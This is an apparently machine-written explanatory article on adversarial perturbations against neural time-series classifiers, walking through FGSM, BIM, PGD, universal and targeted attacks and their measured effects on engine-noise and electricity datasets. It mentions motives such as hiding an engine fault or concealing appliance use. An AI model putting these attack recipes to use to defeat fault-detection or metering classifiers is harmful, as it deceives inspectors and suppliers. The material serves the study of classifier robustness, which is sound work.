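# Adversarial perturbations of vehicle-sensor and electricity-demand time series, and how much accuracy they remove

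## The models, the data and the attack

A time series is a sequence of measurements over time, such as 500 successive samples of an engine's noise or a country's hourly electricity demand over a day. Neural networks are used to diagnose faults from such sequences, recognise which appliance a household has switched on and predict how much power a grid will need. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to one of these sequences, chosen to make the network make a mistake. Researchers first produced such changes for images, in 2014. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019), Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues adapted them to neural networks that classify time series. The only earlier attempt they knew of had fooled a simpler, nearest-neighbour method on one simulated dataset. They had possible attackers in mind, such as a carmaker that wants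 a vehicle to pass an emissions test or a household that wants to hide from its electricity supplier which devices it runs.

### How a network reads a series

Classification means assigning a whole series to one of a fixed set of classes, which a model learns to do from correctly labelled examples. Forecasting means predicting the next values of a series from its past ones. *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification*, a doctoral thesis (Ismail Fawaz, 2020), treats them as separate branches of time-series analysis. They also pose different problems for an attacker. A perturbation may not change a classifier's answer until it moves the series across the boundary between two classes. A forecast shifts a little with almost any change in the input, so what matters is the size of the shift.

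The classifiers in the 2019 study are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a filter, a small set of weights, along the series. At each position, it multiplies the measurements under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. In a simple example from Ismail Fawaz, a filter with three weights of one third each computes a three-point moving average. Training sets the weights to values that help tell the classes apart. The same weights apply at every position, so a filter responds to its pattern wherever it occurs in the series. Each filter produces a new series, and the next layer slides its own filters over these new series.

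Wang, Yan and Oates (2016), in *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the two networks that matter most for the attack results. Their fully convolutional network (FCN) has three convolutional layers, with 128, 256 and 128 filters that span 8, 5 and 3 points. Their residual network (ResNet) has nine convolutional layers in three blocks, each with filters of 8, 5 and 3 points. A shortcut adds each block's input to its output, which makes a deep network easier to train. In the version that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked, the three blocks have 64, 128 and 128 filters per layer. Both networks average each of the last 128 filtered series over time (global average pooling), and a final layer turns these averages into class probabilities.

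Neither network shortens the series between layers, so a value in the last convolutional layer depends on 14 consecutive measurements in FCN and 40 in ResNet. On a series of 500 engine-noise readings, ResNet therefore averages over many short windows, while on a 24-hour demand curve its window covers the whole day. The averaging suggests why small changes can matter. Random noise pushes some windows one way and some the other, so much of it cancels, but a perturbation that pushes every window in the same direction does not.

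ResNet's accuracy made it the natural target. In the review *Deep learning for time series classification* (2018), it came first on 50 of 85 datasets and beat FCN by a statistically significant margin. Newer designs have appeared since, and *GENADA* (2026), a paper on generating attacks, reports that no architecture now performs best on every dataset.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This loss is about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. A gradient attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the measurements to increase the loss.

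### The archive and its datasets

The datasets come from the UCR Time Series Archive, a public collection started at the University of California, Riverside, in 2002. It grew from 16 datasets to 85 in 2015 and 128 in 2018 (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018, *The UCR Time Series Archive*). The 2019 attack study used the 85-dataset version. Each dataset has a fixed division into training and test series, so two groups running the same method should get the same result.

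The archive's series are tidier than real sensor data. Critics have pointed out that the patterns are aligned and of equal length, and that every series belongs to exactly one of the known classes. The archivists accept some of this criticism. They also warn against reporting only a few datasets, and demonstrated the problem with a deliberately crude method that discards the first quarter of every series. It beat the standard baseline on all 20 datasets in a hand-picked set. Over all 85 datasets, counting a gain of at least 1% as a win, it won on 19 and lost or drew on 66. Attack studies that report only three or four datasets deserve the same caution, whether the damage looks large or small.

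All 85 datasets are z-normalised, as Dau, Keogh and colleagues (2018), in *UCR Time Series Classification Archive*, the archive's own guide, confirm. For each series separately, one subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation:

$$z_t = \frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The normalised series has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The archivists normalise the data because raw levels often reflect incidental recording conditions. For example, one dataset tracks the hands of actors who may be drawing a gun. If the camera zooms in, every raw value shifts even though the gesture stays the same.

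Z-normalisation also means that the attack budget ε, the most that an attack may change any one measurement, is expressed in standard deviations of the series under attack. If a household's consumption has a standard deviation of 300 watts over the day, an ε of 0.1 allows a change of up to 30 watts at each reading. The archivists acknowledge that normalising is a mistake in some very rare cases, and electricity could be one of them, because normalising removes the amount of power used and leaves only the shape of the day's consumption.

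The two vehicle-sensor datasets, FordA and FordB, come from a competition at a 2008 IEEE congress on computational intelligence. Each series holds 500 measurements of engine noise, and the task is to decide whether a certain symptom is present in an automotive subsystem. FordA has 3,601 training and 1,320 test series, split roughly equally between the two classes, according to CoCalc's programming tutorial *timeseries classification from scratch*. FordB has 3,636 training and 810 test series.

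FordA and FordB differ in how noisy their test series are. FordA's training and test series both come from typical operating conditions with little noise, according to *XAI for time-series classification leveraging image highlight methods* (2023). *Self-supervised Contrastive Representation Learning for Semi-supervised Time-Series Classification* (2022) describes all of FordB as coming from noisy conditions, but in the dataset's standard description, the training series come from typical conditions and only the test series from noisy ones. On that account, noise absent from the training series already lowers a network's accuracy on FordB before any attack.

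ItalyPowerDemand is much smaller. Each series holds 24 hourly values of Italian electricity demand, and the task is to classify the day as falling in the winter half-year (October to March) or the summer half-year (April to September). sktime's documentation page *load italy power demand* lists 67 training and 1,029 test series. The total, 1,096, equals the number of days in three years when one is a leap year. Z-normalisation removes differences in overall demand between days, so the network has to classify each day by the shape of its demand curve, including when the peaks fall and how deep the night-time trough is.

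SmallKitchenAppliances comes from a British government-sponsored study that recorded electricity use in 251 homes over a month. Each series has 720 readings, one every two minutes for 24 hours, and is classed as kettle, microwave or toaster.

The error rate of a simple nearest-neighbour method gives a rough idea of how hard these tasks are. The method gives each test series the label of the closest training series, measured point by point. According to the archive, it mislabels 33.5% of the test series in FordA, 39.4% in FordB and only 4.5% in ItalyPowerDemand. Point-by-point distance therefore separates winter days from summer days much better than it separates engine noise with the symptom from engine noise without it. A network that does well on the engine data must be relying on subtler cues, which may be easier to disturb.

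### What counts as an adversarial perturbation

Write a series as $X = [x_1, \dots, x_T]$ and the label that the network $f$ gives it as $f(X)$. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues call $X'$ an adversarial example of $X$ when

$$f(X') \neq f(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert X' - X \rVert_p \leq \varepsilon .$$

The label changes, and the change to the series stays within the budget. The subscript $p$ sets how the change is measured. With $p = \infty$, the measure is the largest change at any single time point, and ε for time series usually limits this quantity. With $p = 2$, the measure is the Euclidean distance between the two series. The choice matters when lengths differ, because a change of 0.1 at every point gives a Euclidean distance of about 2.2 over 500 engine-noise readings and about 0.5 over 24 hourly demand values.

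An experimenter can use the definition in two ways. The first is to fix ε, search within it for the change that raises the loss most, and count how many labels flip, which gives an accuracy for each ε. The 2019 study did this with ε = 0.1. The second is to look for the smallest change that flips the label, which gives each series a distance to the decision boundary.

The definition compares the network's new label with its old one, not with the true label, and assumes that the change to the input is too small to alter the true label. A person can check this assumption for a photograph by looking at it, but few people can look at 500 points of engine noise and say whether the symptom is still there. With a large ε, a 24-point demand curve for a winter day might come to resemble one for a summer day, and the network's new label would then hardly be a mistake.

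### What the attacker knows

The word "black-box" covers very different situations, so it helps to spell out what the attacker has.

- Full access, or white-box. The attacker has the network's architecture, parameters and gradients and can compute a perturbation directly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does so in one step, the basic iterative method (BIM) in many small ones.
- A similar dataset, but no view of the model. The attacker trains a substitute model, computes perturbations on that and hopes that they transfer to the real target.
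- Queries that return scores. The attacker submits altered series and reads the class probabilities. By nudging a measurement and watching a probability move, one can estimate the gradient without seeing it.
- Queries that return only a label. A nudge now shows nothing unless the answer flips, so the search usually takes many more attempts.
- Nothing: no model, no data, no replies. What remains is a generic disturbance, and random noise of the same size is the fair comparison for it.

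*ReLATE+* (2025), a paper on defending time-series classifiers, uses "black-box" only for attackers who know nothing of the model's internals and rely on its outputs. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used the same word for an attacker who sees no outputs. They trained ResNet and FCN on the same series, computed perturbations on ResNet and tested them on FCN. This setup favors the attacker, since an outsider would seldom have the target's exact training data.

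Querying a model can expose an attacker, because the model's owner can monitor the queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) describes a detector that looks for suspicious sequences of similar queries, and tests it on image classifiers. The attacks included some that use the model's scores and some that use only its labels. On average, the detector caught an attack within 20 queries on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and within 45 on the larger ImageNet. It may not be as fast on meter readings, which resemble one another far more from day to day than photographs do.

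### Reading the numbers

Suppose an attack lowers a classifier's accuracy from 92% to 22%. The loss is 70 percentage points, or 76% of the original accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of attacked series that the model gets wrong after a perturbation within the budget, so it depends on which series the study attacked. If the study attacked only the series that the model had classified correctly, the success rate is also 76%. If it attacked every test series and counted those already misclassified as successes, the rate is 78%.

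Papers often write "reduced by 57%" without saying whether they mean percentage points or a relative loss. The 2019 study reports a loss of 56.7% on Beef, a dataset of food spectra with just 30 test series, and 56.7% is 17 out of 30. A relative loss of 56.7% would be impossible if the model had classified fewer than 30 series correctly before the attack, so the figure must be in percentage points. Because the test set is so small, accuracy on Beef changes in steps of 3.3 points, compared with less than a tenth of a point on FordA.

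Accuracy can also be compared with chance, which is 50% on a balanced two-class task such as FordA and about 33% on three equally common classes. A disturbance that only obscured the signal would lower a two-class network's accuracy to around 50% and no further. To reach 22%, the perturbation has to push answers systematically toward the wrong class, and reversing every answer would then give 78% accuracy. If a two-class network starts at 92% and the attack flips every answer, accuracy falls only to 8%, because the flips also correct the 8% that were wrong.

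Forecasts have no labels to flip, so studies measure how far the prediction lands from the real value. A common choice is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which for actual values $y_i$ and forecasts $\hat{y}_i$ is

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \frac{y_i - \hat{y}_i}{y_i} \right| .$$

If demand is 100 megawatts in each of two hours and the forecasts are 95 and 110, the errors are 5% and 10% and the MAPE is 7.5%. A rise "of 100%" in MAPE may mean that a small error doubled or that the error grew by 100 percentage points, which is a much larger change. MAPE also counts a forecast 10% too high the same as one 10% too low, although the first leaves a grid operator with idle generators and the second with too little power.

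## How a gradient attack on a time series is computed

During training, backpropagation computes how each weight affects the loss. An attacker extends the same calculation back to the input measurements. The resulting gradient has one value for each time point, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that measurement increases.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed keeping only the sign of each number. Every measurement then moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and Ismail Fawaz and colleagues applied it to time series unchanged:

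$$\eta = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_X J(X, \hat{Y})\right), \qquad X' = X + \eta$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\hat{Y}$ the label used to compute it and $\eta$ the perturbation. The attack raises each measurement by ε where the gradient is positive and lowers it by ε where the gradient is negative. On 500 engine-noise readings, the perturbation is a jagged signal with two levels, ε and −ε. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network, whereas the first attacks on images needed a slow numerical search.

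Taking the sign of the gradient discards information about which time points matter most, but this does not weaken the attack as long as the loss behaves linearly. The budget limits each measurement separately, so changing an unimportant one by the full amount allowed does not reduce how much the important ones can change.

### An example with four measurements

A simple classifier might multiply each of four measurements by a weight and add the products, choosing class A if the sum is positive and class B if it is negative.

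| Time point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | |
| Measurement | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Product | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.15 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Change (ε = 0.1) | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | |
| New measurement | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | |
| New product | 0.15 | −0.3 | −0.175 | 0.225 | −0.10 |

The original score is 0.15, so the classifier predicts A. The logistic formula turns this score into a probability of about 54% for A, and the cross-entropy loss for label A is 0.62. The gradient of that loss is −0.46 times the weights. Its signs are therefore opposite to those of the weights, so FGSM lowers the first, third and fourth measurements and raises the second. The score drops to −0.10, the loss rises to 0.74 and the prediction changes to B.

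Each measurement contributes ε times the size of its weight to the drop, so the largest possible shift is

$$\varepsilon \sum_t |w_t| = 0.1 \times (0.5 + 1.0 + 0.25 + 0.75) = 0.25 .$$

For a linear score, no perturbation that changes each input value by at most ε does more damage than the one computed by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, the attack raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

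Random noise does much less. If each measurement moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the score changes by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. Only two of the sixteen combinations push the score below zero, and one more leaves it at exactly zero. Training on such noise gives little protection against FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an image network on images with every pixel randomly raised or lowered by ε, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% for a network trained normally.

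The best perturbation depends on how the budget measures change. If the budget limits Euclidean distance, the best perturbation is proportional to the gradient, so it changes measurements more where the weights are larger. In the example, a perturbation with the same Euclidean length as the FGSM one, 0.2, could lower the score by 0.27, but it would have to change the second measurement by almost 0.15.

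### Why length can matter

If every weight has size 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the largest possible shift in the weighted sum is 0.1 × 24 × 0.05 = 0.12 for a series of 24 points and 0.1 × 500 × 0.05 = 2.5 for a series of 500. The change at each point is the same size in both cases, but the longer series has more points to change. Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument to explain why networks with thousands of inputs are so easy to fool. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues give a similar explanation for why networks trained on short series proved harder to fool.

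Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the original score grows with length too. In the example above, with a z-normalised series and weights of size 0.05, the highest possible score is 1.2 for 24 points and 25 for 500. The attack shifts the score by a tenth of that maximum at both lengths.

Tanay and Griffin also tested the point on images. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To make them misclassify 99% of the test digits, the perturbation needed a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The typical change was about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra pixels gave the attacker almost no advantage.

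The design of the time-series networks weakens the length argument further. FCN and ResNet average their filtered series over time, so each measurement has less influence on the output in a longer series. If the weights add up to 1.2 at both lengths, the largest shift is 0.12 at both. The longer series then makes the network look more robust to noise but not to attack, because random changes cancel more completely over 500 points than over 24. The attack's shift is about 5 times the standard deviation of the shift from random noise on the short series and 22 times on the long one.

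Length alone cannot predict whether an attack will succeed, because the shift must exceed the original score's distance from the decision boundary. That distance depends on the data and the training.

Real networks are also not fully linear. FCN and ResNet use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network is exactly linear until a unit switches on or off, at which point its gradient can change. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted these linear stretches for image networks and found them more densely packed along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The original image and its FGSM version did not lie on the same stretch. The gradient at the original input can therefore become inaccurate well before the perturbation reaches its maximum allowed size.

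### Many small steps

The basic iterative method (BIM) deals with this by recomputing the gradient as it goes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced it for images. It has three settings: the number of steps $I$, the step size α and the budget ε. On a time series, it works as follows:

1. Start with a copy of the original series.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current copy and move every measurement by α in the direction of its sign.
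3. Clip the result, which means that any measurement now more than ε from its original value goes back to the limit.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until $I$ steps are complete.

In symbols, each step replaces the current series $X'$ with

$$\min\left\{X + \varepsilon,\; \max\left\{X - \varepsilon,\; X' + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_X J(X', \hat{Y})\right)\right\}\right\} .$$

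Ismail Fawaz and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and left the other settings at the defaults of CleverHans, a software library of attacks. The library's documentation, CleverHans' *attacks module*, gives these as ten steps of 0.05. Suppose a measurement starts at 0.40 and the attack lowers it at each step. It moves to 0.35 and then to 0.30, where clipping cancels any further decrease. Two steps are enough to reach the limit, and the other eight let the attack reverse direction at any time point where the gradient changes sign. With these settings, a measurement can end only at its original value or at 0.05 or 0.1 above or below it.

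The image version of the attack also keeps every pixel between 0 and 255. The time-series version has no such limit, so it can push a household's power reading below zero, which a supplier could easily notice.

On the four-point linear example, BIM gives the same answer as FGSM because the gradient's signs never change. The two differ when the loss rises and then falls again. For example, if a network gives the wrong answer only when one measurement rises by between 0.1 and 0.3, FGSM succeeds with ε = 0.2 but overshoots the range with ε = 0.5. BIM, with steps of 0.05, enters the range and then oscillates around the point of highest loss. Unlike FGSM, it doesn't have to use the whole budget. A large FGSM step also adds a lot of change that doesn't help mislead the network, which is how Ismail Fawaz and colleagues explain FGSM's weakness at large ε.

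*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) compared one-step and many-step attacks on a network that classified 78% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When the attacks pushed each image toward the class the network considered least likely, one step reduced accuracy to 30.8% at a budget of 2 pixel levels out of 255 and to 29.5% at a budget of 16, so the larger budget made little difference. Many steps reduced it to 23.3% and 0.7% at the same budgets. BIM, which pushes away from the correct class without aiming at another, still left 25.9% at a budget of 16. On that task, small steps helped far more when the attack aimed at a particular wrong class.

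For time series, BIM's advantage over FGSM looks more dependable. In *Untargeted, Targeted and Universal Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Time Series*, Rathore, Basak and colleagues (2021) attacked ResNets on 54 UCR datasets, and BIM lowered accuracy further than FGSM on every one. With ten steps, BIM takes about ten times as much computation as FGSM.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest allowed point. When the budget limits each measurement separately, clipping finds that point. BIM is therefore "essentially projected gradient descent" on the negative loss, as *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) puts it.

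The attack called PGD is usually BIM with a random start. The attacker first adds random noise within the budget, then takes the same clipped steps. In *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016), the only setting that PGD adds to BIM is whether to use this random start. The library's defaults differ, with 40 steps of 0.01 for PGD.

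A random start lets the attacker run the attack several times and keep the most damaging result. To check whether PGD was missing much stronger perturbations, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs produced very different perturbations, but their final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better. Their evidence comes from two datasets of small images, and a network trained on a few dozen demand curves may behave differently.

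The 2019 time-series study started BIM only from the original series. The accuracy it reports for each dataset is therefore an upper limit on the accuracy under the worst perturbation within the budget. A stronger attack could lower accuracy further, which matters most for the datasets where this attack barely worked. Papernot and colleagues warn that, in benchmarks generally, high accuracy under attack may mean either a robust model or a weak attack.

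Later variants change how the steps are taken. *ReLATE+* lists the momentum iterative method, which carries part of the earlier steps' direction into the next one, and AutoPGD, which adjusts the step size during the attack. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) rates PGD as stronger and more reliable than BIM, but notes that all these methods were designed mainly for images. *GENADA* still counts FGSM, iterative FGSM and PGD as the standard baselines. All of these methods need the model's gradients, which an attacker without access to the model has to estimate from queries or take from a substitute model.

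### True labels or predicted labels

The loss in these formulas needs a label, which can be either the true one or the one the network predicted. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues did not use the test labels, so their attacks pushed each series away from the network's own prediction. The CleverHans library does the same if the user supplies no label. It keeps the network's first prediction as the label throughout the attack, because an attack that updated the label after succeeding would start to push the series back.

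The library uses this default to avoid an effect that Kurakin and colleagues named label leaking. When they trained a network on FGSM images computed from the true labels, it became more accurate on such images than on the originals. The FGSM change was so simple and predictable that the network could learn to infer the true label from it. They therefore recommended using the predicted label instead. But the effect concerns networks trained on perturbed examples, and Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked networks trained in the ordinary way.

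An attack that uses the predicted label can correct the network's answer on a series it already gets wrong. Suppose the four-point series above belongs to class B, so the network's answer, A, is wrong. An attack on the predicted label lowers the score to −0.10, which changes the answer to B. An attack on the true label would raise the score to 0.40 and make the network more confident in A.

When such an attack flips every answer on a two-class task, the new accuracy is 100% minus the original, as in the earlier example of a fall from 92% to 8%. In the results that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues published with their code, BIM did this on several datasets, cutting accuracy from 61.1% to 38.9% on Wine, from 64.1% to 35.9% on Herring and from 87.2% to 12.8% on yoga. On DiatomSizeReduction, where the network's original accuracy was only 30.1%, both attacks raised it, to 46.7% with FGSM and 34.6%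 with BIM.

Rathore and colleagues computed the loss from the true labels, with the same budget and the same ten steps of 0.05. Their networks' original accuracies are nearly identical to those in the 2019 study, so the two teams probably attacked the same trained networks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Before attack | BIM, predicted label | BIM, true label |
|---|---|---|---|
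| DiatomSizeReduction | 30.1 | 34.6 | 3.9 |
| RefrigerationDevices | 51.7 | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| ElectricDevices | 73.5 | 31.2 | 21.7 |
| Car | 93.3 | 6.7 | 0 |
| Plane | 100 | 56.2 | 56.2 |
| Trace | 100 | 52.0 | 52.0 |

When the network classifies a series correctly, the true and predicted labels are the same, so the two attacks are identical. The difference between the last two columns therefore comes entirely from series that the network misclassified before the attack. On Car, the 6.7% accuracy under the predicted-label attack comes only from such series, which the attack pushed into the correct class. On Plane and Trace, the network made no mistakes before the attack, so the columns agree.

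The gap can't be larger than the network's original error rate. It is small for an accurate network and large for a poor one, so the 2019 study understates the damage most on the datasets where its networks were weakest. An attacker with a specific goal would rarely make this error. For example, a household that wants to hide its kettle knows that the kettle was on, and has no reason to alter the reading if the supplier's model already classifies it as a toaster.

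## Tests with full access to the model: engine noise and electricity use

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues trained a separate ResNet on each of the archive's 85 datasets, then perturbed every test series with FGSM and with BIM, at ε = 0.1 and without using the true labels. Accuracy fell on 84 of the datasets. They reported an average loss of 43.2 percentage points for FGSM and 56.89 for BIM.

In the results that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues published with their code, accuracy over all 85 datasets averages 83.2% before the attack, 40.0% after FGSM and 27.3% after BIM. The FGSM loss agrees with the paper, but the BIM loss is 55.9 points, so the paper's 56.89 is probably a typing error for 55.89. BIM reduced accuracy more than FGSM on 77 datasets, by the same amount on four, and slightly less on four, all of which are sets of finger-bone outlines.

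### The engine and electricity results

The table gives ResNet's accuracy in percent and the loss under BIM in points.

| Dataset | Classes | Before attack | FGSM | BIM | Loss under BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | engine noise with or without a symptom | 91.8 | 33.9 | 21.6 | 70.2 |
| FordB | the same, with noisier test recordings | 91.1 | 27.8 | 14.3 | 76.8 |
| ItalyPowerDemand | winter or summer half-year | 95.9 | 92.5 | 91.6 | 4.3 |
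| SmallKitchenAppliances | kettle, microwave, toaster | 78.9 | 40.5 | 21.9 | 57.0 |
| LargeKitchenAppliances | dishwasher, tumble dryer, washing machine | 90.4 | 74.7 | 65.3 | 25.1 |
| ElectricDevices | seven kinds of household device | 73.5 | 48.6 | 31.2 | 42.3 |

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues report that the attacks decreased accuracy on FordA by 57.9% and 70.2%. These figures are differences between the columns above, in percentage points. Relative to the original accuracy, the losses are 63% and 76%.

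Both engine results lie far below the 50% that guessing would give, so the perturbations turned most answers around.

The true loss of accuracy is probably even larger, because the attack used predicted labels and so could correct some wrong answers. ResNet misclassified 8.2% of FordA's test series before the attack. If BIM corrected all of them, only 13.4% of the series kept a correct label, and the corrections make up the rest of the 21.6% accuracy measured after the attack. An attack using the true labels would therefore have left an accuracy between 13.4% and 21.6%. The same calculation gives 5.4% to 14.3% for FordB and 87.5% to 91.6% for ItalyPowerDemand, where the loss could be as much as eight points instead of four.

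Ismail Fawaz and colleagues give hiding an engine problem as the reason to attack FordA, and for that purpose only missed symptoms matter. They do not report missed symptoms and false alarms separately, but the overall accuracy implies a minimum for the misses. About half of the test series show the symptom, so with 21.6% of all answers correct, the network can have recognised at most about 43% of those series. It therefore missed the symptom in at least about 57% of the engines that had it, and possibly in close to 100%.

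The attack reduced ResNet's accuracy by 6.6 points more on FordB than on FordA. The noise in FordB's test recordings probably doesn't explain this, because ResNet was almost equally accurate on the two datasets before the attack, even though its FordB training series had little noise. Its accuracy held up under ordinary recording noise but not under the noise computed for the attack. The difference between the two datasets may not mean much, because the published results come from a single trained network per dataset, and another training run could change them.

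On ItalyPowerDemand, BIM lowers accuracy by 4.3 points, equal to 44 of the 1,029 test days. Among the datasets that lost accuracy, only Two_Patterns, an artificial set, lost less.

Results for appliance recognition fall in between, but they vary widely. On SmallKitchenAppliances, accuracy fell below one third, the rate expected from guessing. On LargeKitchenAppliances, which has the same series length and number of classes, the network still classified almost two thirds of the series correctly. On Computers, a related dataset in which the network tells desktop computers from laptops by their electricity use, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 24.0%. The resistance is therefore specific to one dataset of national demand curves, or to the network that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues trained on it, rather than a property of electricity data in general.

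### Why the demand classifier held up

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest two reasons why some datasets are harder to attack. One is that some have short series, and those in ItalyPowerDemand are the shortest in the archive. The other is that some datasets are artificial, including three of the six hardest to attack. Their classes were designed to look different, so a change too small to notice may not be enough to move a series from one class to another.

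Their own results allow a test of the first idea. Sixteen of the 85 datasets have fewer than 90 points per series. The table lists these 16 by length, with ResNet's accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Points | Before attack | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ItalyPowerDemand | 24 | 95.9 | 91.6 |
| synthetic_control | 60 | 100 | 94.0 |
| SonyAIBORobotSurfaceII | 65 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| SonyAIBORobotSurface | 70 | 96.8 | 82.2 |
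| Ten sets of finger-bone outlines (average) | 80 | 79.1 | 14.4 |
| TwoLeadECG | 82 | 100 | 0.4 |
| MoteStrain | 84 | 92.4 | 68.8 |

Short length could explain the smaller losses on the four shortest datasets, but the pattern doesn't hold for longer series. When length rises from 70 time steps to 80, the loss rises from 15 percentage points to an average of 65, which is more than the average over the whole archive. TwoLeadECG, a set of heartbeats with 82 time steps each, lost nearly all its accuracy. Two_Patterns has 128 time steps and lost only 3.3 percentage points, while LargeKitchenAppliances has 720 and lost 25.1. A very short series may well make attacks less effective, but four datasets are weak evidence for this, and one of them is artificial.

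The second idea does not hold as a general rule either. On the archive's three other artificial datasets, BIM cut accuracy from 96.6% to 4.6% (MALLAT), from 83.5% to 11.8% (ChlorineConcentration) and from 100% to 36.1% (ShapeletSim).

The attack does not always fail when the classes are well separated. Good separation might seem to explain the result on ItalyPowerDemand, where the simple nearest-neighbour method mislabels only 4.5% of the test series. But the same method mislabels none of Coffee, which holds spectrographs of two kinds of bean, and about 0.5% of wafer, which holds sensor readings from chip manufacturing. BIM still lowered ResNet's accuracy from 100% to 35.7% on Coffee and from 99.8% to 7.3% on wafer.

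The likely reason is that two classes of nearly identical curves are easy to separate if they differ slightly but consistently, and a change of a tenth of a standard deviation can then erase the difference. On ItalyPowerDemand, the distance to the decision boundary seems to be larger. In an example from Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, FGSM flips the label only once ε reaches 0.3. Summer and winter demand curves may differ by more than 0.1 at many hours of the day, though nobody has measured this directly.

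A weak attack is another possibility. If a network is extremely confident, its gradient can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and then neither FGSM nor BIM changes the series. That does not seem to have happened in the example with ε = 0.3, because with a zero gradient FGSM would have had no effect at any ε. The published results don't show whether it happened on the other test days.

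Accuracy rose on only one dataset, DiatomSizeReduction, which consists of outlines of single-celled algae and has only 16 training series. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attribute its low original accuracy to overfitting, meaning the network fitted those few examples too closely to work on new ones. Accuracy rose because the attack happened to correct some wrong answers, so the rise is not evidence of robustness. Leaving the dataset out would change the average losses by less than one point.

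### One perturbation for every series

Rathore and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 54 UCR datasets with more than two classes. This excludes FordA, FordB and ItalyPowerDemand, so their work can't confirm the contrast between engine noise and national demand. They reused the networks that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues trained. They included the household-device datasets and added two kinds of attack that the earlier study lacks.

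The first is a universal perturbation: a single pattern that an attacker can add to any series from a dataset. They compute it from the training series as follows:

1. Start with a pattern of zeros.
2. Take a training series that the network classifies correctly and that FGSM is able to flip, and add the current pattern to it.
3. If the network still gives the right label, find the smallest step along the gradient that changes it, and add that step to the pattern.
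4. Clip the pattern so that no value exceeds ε, again 0.1.
5. Go on to the next series. Stop when the pattern fools the network on 90% of the series, or after ten passes through the data.

The second addition is a targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses which wrong label the network should give. Rathore and colleagues tried every wrong label for every test series and counted how often the network gave the chosen one. The table shows accuracy in percent for the five electricity datasets in their study, and the last column shows the share of targeted BIM attacks that succeeded.

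| Dataset | Before attack | Universal | FGSM | BIM | Targeted BIM success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmallKitchenAppliances | 78.9 | 33.3 | 41.6 | 14.4 | 58.5 |
| LargeKitchenAppliances | 90.4 | 90.7 | 69.9 | 60.3 | 29.7 |
| ElectricDevices | 73.5 | 48.2 | 43.8 | 21.7 | 34.0 |
| RefrigerationDevices | 51.7 | 53.9 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 90.9 |
| ScreenType | 60.8 | 46.1 | 11.2 | 2.9 | 90.3 |

Rathore and colleagues report lower accuracy under BIM than the 2019 study, for example 14.4% instead of 21.9% on SmallKitchenAppliances, because they attacked the true labels, not because their BIM was stronger.

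On ElectricDevices, one fixed pattern lowered accuracy nearly as much as an FGSM perturbation computed separately for each series, and on SmallKitchenAppliances it lowered accuracy more. The network probably gave every SmallKitchenAppliances series the same label, which would produce the 33.3% accuracy if the three classes were equally common. The pattern did not lower accuracy on LargeKitchenAppliances or RefrigerationDevices, but it did on 45 of the 54 datasets. It worked very poorly on Two_Patterns, synthetic_control and CBF, the same artificial datasets on which FGSM and BIM had worked poorly.

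An attacker can prepare a universal pattern in advance and add it to the readings as they arrive. FGSM and BIM compute each change from the whole series, so they can't alter a morning's meter readings until the evening's readings exist. Building a universal pattern also takes little data. On a dataset of fish outlines, Rathore and colleagues needed less than 10% of the training series to build a pattern that left the network wrong on 70% of the test series. The attacker still needs access to the network's gradients while building the pattern.

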